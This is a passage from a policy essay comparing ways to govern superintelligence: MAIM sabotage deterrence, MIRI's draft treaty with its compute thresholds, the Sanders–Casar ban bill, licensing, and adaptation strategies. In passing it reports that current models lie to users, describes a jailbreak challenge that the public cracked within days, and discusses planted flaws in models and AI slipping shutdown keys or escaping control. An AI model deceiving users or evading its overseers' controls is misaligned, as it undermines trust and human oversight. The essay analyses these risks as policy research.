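MIRI also found that the proposed remedy is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But if a state cannot detect violations without inspections, its threat is weak until it has them. The later reply proposes that states start with espionage and move to agreed inspections as both sides tire of the risk. This could work if spies can see enough at the beginning. Otherwise a state would have to threaten something unrelated to AI to get its inspectors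 in, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

### Stopping it

The case that sabotage would work looks strong at first. Hendrycks and Khoja note that data centres are enormous, hot and hard to bury, and that companies' security was very lax in 2025. They add that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting everything would take money and time away from AI development.

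MIRI doubts that such attacks could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Malware aimed at AI chips would have to work across different machines run by different organisations, and the owners could switch off the power before it spread far. In two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but the essay reports that sabotage never halted AI development in the games observed. Such games are weak evidence because their results depend on their designers' assumptions, though they show what informed players expect.

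*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, responded to the strategy in the month it appeared. In Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage. He adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, to make the American military afraid to rely on them. The supply chain may be the best target, since it has fewer critical points than a country's data centres do. But many of those points are in third countries, and an embargo or attack on them would leave the leader with the chips it already had.

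Rehman and his co-authors also doubted that a state would give in to the threat even if it was credible. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that halts its project loses the project, which is about what sabotage would cost it. A little algebra makes the objection clearer. Let V be what the state gains by finishing, compared with stopping. Let L be what it loses if sabotage succeeds, again compared with stopping, and let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds. The threat deters a state that weighs these averages only if

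q > V / (V + L)

If V is ten times L, sabotage must have more than a 91 per cent chance of success. As L approaches zero, the required chance approaches 100 per cent. A cautious government might give in at a lower chance, and one that feared defeat might hold out at a higher one.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that even a rival that races on will have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and may avoid the riskiest methods if those are most likely to provoke an attack. They added that a rival that fortifies its projects and refuses to talk will reveal its intentions. These benefits would be real, but they would only slow a determined rival, so the objection still applies to any hope that the threat of sabotage alone will stop one.

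A deterring state can increase L by threatening more than the AI project. MIRI describes this as a move from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which makes the rival regret the act even if it succeeds. Punishment could deter more strongly but would bring both countries much closer to war. Reducing V is safer. If China stopped its own project as well, the United States would no longer have to choose between finishing first and falling behind. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to use sabotage would accept limits on itself too. If China kept building instead, its threat would give the United States even more reason to finish.

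### Daring to try

China might value its independence enough to take great risks for it. Delaney argues that no American promise of restraint would be very reassuring, because nobody could enforce it once the United States was dominant. The United States might not want to crush China, since trade would be more profitable, but the Chinese government would be unwise to count on that.

However, no nuclear power has fought a major direct war with another. Computer intrusions are routine, but missile strikes on American soil would be an enormous escalation. Delaney notes that any long-range missile China could use for such a strike would apparently make the United States fear a nuclear attack. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back.

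The leader might also refuse to yield. Delaney thinks most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but hawks in Washington could see any concession as weakness. China has issued so many "final warnings" that the United States may think it is bluffing. China could make its threats more believable by starting with small attacks and escalating slowly, though each attack would give the United States a reason to retaliate.

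Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that threatening its project can be self-defence. They say other states could even regard the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. This is a persuasive account of how a frightened government would think, but a much weaker legal argument, because every state that feared a rival's data centre could make the same claim.

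"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that norms will change and notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted it after they had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the time a superintelligence had shown its power in a similar way, sabotage might no longer be possible.

### An attack and a research programme

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's research programme, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate against an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare their proposal with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a bomb. The comparison helps them answer Wildeford and Delaney's objection that retaliation would be unreliable and attackers hard to identify. The objection fails because MAIM doesn't need retaliation, and a developer may give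 up on a project that keeps failing even if it never learns who is responsible.

But the same difference makes MAIM more dangerous in a crisis. Under MAD, a nuclear power that isn't sure whether an attack has begun can usually wait, because it has enough protected weapons to strike back afterwards. A state that isn't sure about a rival's AI project has more reason to act quickly, because the finished system might be able to block any sabotage. The Iranian comparison isn't very reassuring either, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both do.

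In their 2025 commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They may be right about where the fear comes from, and clearer warnings and inspections would probably reduce it. But a government that openly adopted MAIM would be telling its rival to expect an attack, giving the rival a reason to hide its work or finish it sooner. Of the objections, this one and the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing have the least satisfactory answers.

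Mazarr would replace the threat with mutual promises not to attack AI projects, backed by better intelligence and by data centres that are dispersed and hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. Protected data centres would reassure a government that feared a surprise attack on its own projects, but would alarm one that was more worried about what its rival was building.

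MIRI would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other states could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But everyone, including countries with no plan to dominate others, would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Deterrence with a red line this early comes close to a ban enforced by the threat of attack. Yudkowsky called for something similar in 2023, an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

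## Banning superintelligence or licensing its builders

People who want to ban superintelligence want a rule that binds every developer, including the ones they trust. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so one built in a friendly democracy would endanger everyone as much as one built by a dictatorship. They also think restraint by a few developers would achieve little, because others would continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

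Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

A ban also avoids the question of whose superintelligence would be acceptable, because nobody would have one. Scher and colleagues point out that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A government that fears those people can therefore support a ban even if it doesn't expect machines to go rogue.

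The argument is less persuasive to a developer that believes it has solved alignment, because it would see a ban as giving up an enormous prize to avoid a danger that no longer exists. The developer may be right, but it would struggle to prove this to a rival.

Many people who call for a ban want to postpone superintelligence rather than ban it permanently. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. MIRI also wants a halt that could eventually end.

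### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* condenses the fifteen articles of its November 2025 draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would run the system from day to day. In an emergency, its director could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

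The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the coalition would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build one. These are the limits:

| Training compute | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Training without a report or approval |
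| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No training, apart from special exemptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | No training, apart from special exemptions |

The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the compute limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

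A developer in the middle band would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it needed. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and approve the training run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exemptions for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, sometimes above the upper limit. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from two foreign governments, even though the model would be nowhere near superintelligence.

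Compute limits are useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft covers any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

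The figure of 16 chips comes from how long a small cluster would take to reach the training limits. The time is the training compute divided by the number of operations the chips complete each second. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. For the lower limit, this gives

10²² / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

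Someone with an unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule within about a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level, which is a hundred times higher. A lower limit would close part of this gap, but inspectors would then have to search for much smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

### Limits on research

Training limits would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP with only

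10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

After just over four years, this would fall below 10²² FLOP, where nobody has to report anything. The council could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. A single discovery could also greatly reduce the compute required. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

MIRI would therefore restrict research on more capable general-purpose models, on ways to train them with much less compute, and on training methods that spread a run across many separate computers. It would also restrict work on designing and manufacturing more efficient AI chips. Researchers could continue to work on narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to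 do the restricted work, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.

MIRI's precedent for restricting research is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone discovered it. But most early nuclear weapons research took place in government laboratories, while students and companies around the world publish machine-learning research openly. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not enthusiastic about it here. A free society may find this the hardest part of the agreement to accept, but without it the training limits would become useless within a few years.

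### Countries that stay out

Only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to a superintelligence if left unsupervised. The coalition would use export controls to keep this equipment from everyone else. Members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they could not obstruct other members' reasonable efforts to do so. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to sign as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could instead promise to follow the rules and accept inspections, as it already does with nuclear controls.

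If a country tried to build a superintelligence, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after other methods had failed, they could use narrow cyber or military attacks. The attackers would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the project stopped. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

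These rules would make an attack more orderly than under MAIM, but they would not make it legal. A treaty cannot remove the UN Charter's protection from a country that has not signed the treaty. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia, Britain or France could veto this even if the United States and China agreed. If Russia stayed out, the coalition would be threatening a nuclear power with sabotage, and most of the dangers of MAIM would return.

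Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once the United States and China lead the way. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that refused could face sanctions. Their expectation seems plausible for countries that depend on American or Chinese technology, but less so for a nuclear power already under sanctions.

The plan would give China equal power over the rules, so it addresses Salib's point that China won't permanently accept second place. But the United States would have to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback, along with the loss of useful AI, harm to industry and the risk that inspectors leak secrets. They wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

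MIRI therefore suggests starting much smaller. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials, warn each other before major training runs and test inspection methods. Binding limits would come later. This path is more realistic than asking for the whole treaty at once, but AI companies would keep improving their models during the early stages. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay makes a halt harder to monitor.

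### How an agreement would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest the limits might end once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse and proliferation. They also suggest creating a single, globally monitored development project. This could take decades. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

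A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, cooperate while the others made sure it could no longer pursue superintelligence. Complying would make withdrawal nearly pointless for a country that wanted to build superintelligence, but a government that had already decided to leave would have little reason to comply.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, would make both the agreement and the notice period much shorter. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), he surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly explained how a dissatisfied member could leave, and that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a five-year compute limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address rogue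 AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members still disagreed after five years, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end.

This arrangement favors any member that wants to resume building, because such a member could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that approval by only some members might be enough, though the others would then have less control over rules they had agreed to follow. He also warns that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing to build faster.

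Members could leave Finke's agreement earlier if extraordinary events gave them a reason. He bases the four months' notice on how quickly an outsider could catch up. He imagines a country outside the agreement, once far behind, that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members want to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a twelve-month notice period the outsider could finish eight months before the members were free to respond.

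Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. MIRI can propose a longer notice period because it expects the coalition to keep chips from outsiders, whereas Finke assumes that members may be unable to prevent or predict a build-up elsewhere. His notice period would also need to change if construction became faster. Short notice also gives the remaining members less time to react when one of them leaves in order to race.

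Requiring an extraordinary event before a country can withdraw from a treaty may not restrain a powerful government much. The 1972 treaty that limited missile defences had a similar clause, and the United States used it to leave in 2002, citing the threat of attacks by terrorists and rogue states. A government determined to build superintelligence could probably find an event to cite.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

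On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence in the United States. Their press release, published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

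A separate summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a much broader definition that included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders announced his plan on 3 September, the same day OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the broader definition might have banned a model that was already being released. The wording in the press release is less likely to cover existing AI, though people could still argue about what "most domains" means.

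The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

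Casar also emphasised a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. The ban is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to their users. A strict reading of the ban on deception could therefore cover many existing products, while a loose reading might let through almost anything. The new department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

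People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

The American ban would take effect before any agreement with China. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But these clauses would not bind foreign developers, and the pause at home could outlast the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied to calls for voluntary commitments by saying that no other industry works that way. That is a fair criticism of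 American companies that want to choose their own rules, but it doesn't address the concern about Chinese companies.

The law could make an American request for a Chinese ban more credible. It could also weaken the American position, because a negotiator who follows Salib's advice would want to trade American restraint for Chinese restraint, and a permanent ban gives up much of that bargaining power before talks begin. The sponsors answer that a superintelligence would be too dangerous for the United States to build, regardless of what China does.

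The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees at leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won the House and Senate in November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even a Democratic Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto by Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", by which he meant AI in general.

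### Letting some developers build

Supporters of licensing think a complete ban would fail or give up too much, and would rather let some developers build under supervision. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. That month, in "Governance of superintelligence", he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. For projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, the body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment.

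The three men argued that superintelligence would bring great benefits and that stopping it would require something like global surveillance, which might still fail. They also proposed exempting less powerful models, including open-source ones. OpenAI would be a likely licence holder, so it had an interest in a system that kept newcomers out. Any leading company would have the same interest, and this doesn't make the proposal wrong. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that safety standards and reporting to regulators were needed, and also considered licensing.

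A few American proposals resemble a licence. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), which covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part in federal testing, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence and, similarly, require federal approval for advanced systems below that level.

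The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary system. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release. Reportedly, this is Executive Order 14409 and it rules out mandatory licensing. Under a voluntary process, officials may learn about a dangerous model in time to object, but a company can decline to take part. An executive order binds federal agencies, so it would not stop Congress from creating a licence by law, and a later president can revoke it.

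Licensing requires a test that distinguishes safe developers from dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. Finke ran into much the same problem when he looked for conditions that could end a compute limit. He describes how paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model designed to resist misuse. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A regulator that relied on the paid testers' results could have licensed the model before these flaws were found.

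Finke also considers other tests. A group of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen enough, but governments might disagree with them about which risks mattered most. Regulators could look for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A mathematical proof that a system was safe would be much more convincing, but many developers think it is out of reach.

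Even a perfect safety test would exclude only careless developers. To exclude hostile ones, the licensing authority would have to judge what each owner intended and whether its successors would share those intentions. Engineers can't determine this, and rival governments are unlikely to agree about it.

### Who would grant the licences

A country could license companies under its own laws, but foreign governments would have little reason to trust its regulator. The Chinese government would see an American agency that licensed OpenAI to build a superintelligence as part of the American project. An international inspectorate like the IAEA might be more credible, but somebody would still have to decide who may build a superintelligence, which is the hardest part. The IAEA checks how countries use nuclear material, while national regulators license reactors and a separate treaty determines which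 countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

One option is to allow only a single builder. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits among themselves. This would end the race between members, but the result would depend on who joined. If only the United States and China ran it, it would be a joint monopoly. MIRI's plan could also lead to a joint monopoly, since the two countries would control the council and would have to agree on any monitored project that followed the ban.

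A joint US-Chinese project would be better than a race in one respect, because each country could see what the other was doing and neither would need to fear coming second. The two governments would still have to decide whose orders the system followed and what happened when they disagreed. If both had to approve every important use, there would be less risk of either government using the system alone, but it might be useless in a dispute between them. If one could use it without the other's approval, the fear of coming second would return within the project.

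The excluded countries would be in a worse position than under a ban. If India gave up superintelligence under a treaty that bound everyone, it would lose the possible benefits, but no rival would get them either. Under a joint monopoly, India would give up those benefits while two foreign governments acquired a system that might make those governments far more powerful. India might accept this if it expected to lose the race anyway and thought two cautious builders were safer than ten hurried ones. The licence holders could also offer cheap access to AI, medical discoveries, a share of the profits or protection against attack.

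India would have to trust these offers for a very long time. The United States and China would need India's cooperation, or at least its restraint, until the project succeeded, but afterwards they might need neither. A promise to share the benefits would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the system. Delaney thought China should not accept the same kind of promise from the United States.

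Giving excluded countries some control over the project would be more convincing than promising them money. They could have seats on the licensing authority and votes on what the AI does. Finke mentions proposals in which the members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. A licensed project could also give keys to countries that weren't building anything. But a country could use its key to blackmail the others, and Finke doesn't assume that such a scheme will be ready in time. The keys would also have to keep working after the project had built an AI much better than people at getting around them.

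The leading powers may force smaller countries to accept the system by denying them chips or threatening sanctions. That could work as long as building a superintelligence requires rare equipment and a lot of money. If it became cheap enough for the excluded countries to build their own, those that had never freely agreed to the system would have little reason to obey it.

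## Accepting the spread and preparing for it

Every plan to restrict superintelligence becomes harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. Some researchers conclude that governments should spend less effort on stopping dangerous AI from spreading and more on helping society withstand it. They argue that prevention will eventually fail, and that a serious attempt at it would take away too much freedom. Most of them were writing about criminals and terrorists using AI well short of superintelligence, and it isn't obvious that the argument also applies to a rival state's superintelligence.

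### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects to the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* to deny advanced AI to terrorists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that AI may soon help people hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people will try, and that a single attack could kill millions. But she doesn't think strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage this danger.

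Training the world's best model costs more each year, so a government that wants to restrict the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous projects. But the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. If that level is enough to help a novice make smallpox, the government has to keep it from more people every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This roughly matches the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite.

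Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the newest models to repair common software, teach infrastructure companies what to expect, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, or start using it sooner by forecasting dangerous abilities better. She therefore opposes permanent restriction as a goal but accepts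 some restriction to gain time. Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe denial as a way to gain time for defence, so the two positions are closer than her title suggests.

Some developers already work in roughly this way. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release and let selected organisations use it for defence. A head start like this helps only if it lasts long enough and the organisations use it to fix the vulnerabilities.

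Toner exempts frontier AI from her argument. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of groups able to build the giant clusters that frontier training requires. She is much less confident about adapting to an AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with others misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. If several dangers arrived within a few years, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances".

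The first superintelligence would be a frontier system, so someone could agree with Toner and still try to restrict who builds it. But it would be at the frontier only while it was new, and by her reasoning the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls over time. Frontier controls could delay a second superintelligence, but society would still need to use that time to prepare.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

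Bernardi and colleagues offer a method for finding such uses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. In their account, a developer builds a capability, other people obtain it, and someone uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that then has wider effects. Most policy for advanced AI tries to change what developers build or who can obtain it. Adaptation deals with the later steps, where society can still avoid the dangerous use, defend against it, or remedy the resulting harm.

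Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid. Governments could make an attempt less likely by cooperating to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and by looking for intruders already inside the grid's computers. Grid operators could make an attempt less likely to succeed by using AI to find and patch weaknesses, and by sharing warnings with one another. If the power fails anyway, hospitals can use backup generators, engineers can follow a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the losses.

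These measures multiply one another's effects. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is

attempts × chance of success × average loss per success

In a hypothetical year with 20 attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success and an average loss of $500 million if it succeeds, the expected loss is $1 billion. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the chance of success and remedy halves the loss from each success, the expected loss falls to $125 million, even though no single measure is very effective.

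The calculation works only if the country can recover and the attacker cannot defeat all three kinds of protection at once. Terrorists who switch off a grid usually can't stop the repair crews as well, but a hostile superintelligence might. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. One of their remedies is for government agencies to remove harmful AIs from critical roles, much as competition authorities intervene in companies' decisions, which assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. They also note that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms became widely understood.

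### The missing bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject nonproliferation as a strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and that criminals will ignore licensing rules. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, they add that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that requirement is hard to avoid. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI.

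Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and MIRI's treaty and Amodei's coalition both depend on them. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but they think the controls do little to keep an ability from the public when open models are only months behind closed ones. Their argument is therefore strongest for abilities that already exist and weaker for the first superintelligence, which will probably need an enormous number of chips.

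They argue that to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license developers and restrict both open weights and paid access to capable models. It might then want to approve every new model and limit researchers' movement between countries. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

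Their main precedent is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption. The government imposed export controls, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is good evidence that governments can overreact to a useful technology. But an advanced AI might plan and carry out a crime, whereas encryption could only help people hide one.

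Kapoor and Narayanan also think that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, as the computer worms that targeted Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s. A leak or a cheaper training method could also defeat the controls, leaving society with no other defenses prepared. They would rather pay people to find flaws in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids, and restrict the materials needed for bioweapons. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but the tools mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems being tested.

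They admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. This explains why governments neglect resilience, but it also makes relying on resilience risky. A government that gives up on controls won't necessarily get better at protecting hospitals.

### Speeding up defence

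In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants defensive technologies to arrive before the dangers they are meant to stop. He calls this defensive acceleration, and favours technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack and that don't give more power to a central authority. He argues that speeding up all technology risks a catastrophe or a protector who seizes permanent control. He also argues that central control fails when the central authority is the source of danger, and that slowing down all technology rewards whoever cheats.

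Airborne disease is his clearest example. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might reduce transmission by a factor of 4. Quick tests that tell infected people to stay at home might reduce it by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. Measures that together cut transmission by a factor of 18 would reduce that to 0.83, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. The 18 comes from multiplying guesses about each measure, which works only if the measures act independently and nearly everyone uses them. But filters would help against a natural virus, a terrorist's virus or one designed by a foreign AI, and nobody would have to know in advance who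 would attack. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep". The alternative, hunting down every potential attacker, would need a dominant power with worldwide surveillance.

Buterin would like to delay superintelligence as well as prepare for its spread, and he supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware. If legal liability for AI harms wasn't enough, he would want a way to switch off 90 to 99 per cent of the world's computing power for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every chip, so no government could keep its own chips running while its rivals' chips stopped. This would need a great deal of central coordination, even though his philosophy is based on decentralisation, but it would give people time to build the defences.

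### Open weights as a check on monopoly

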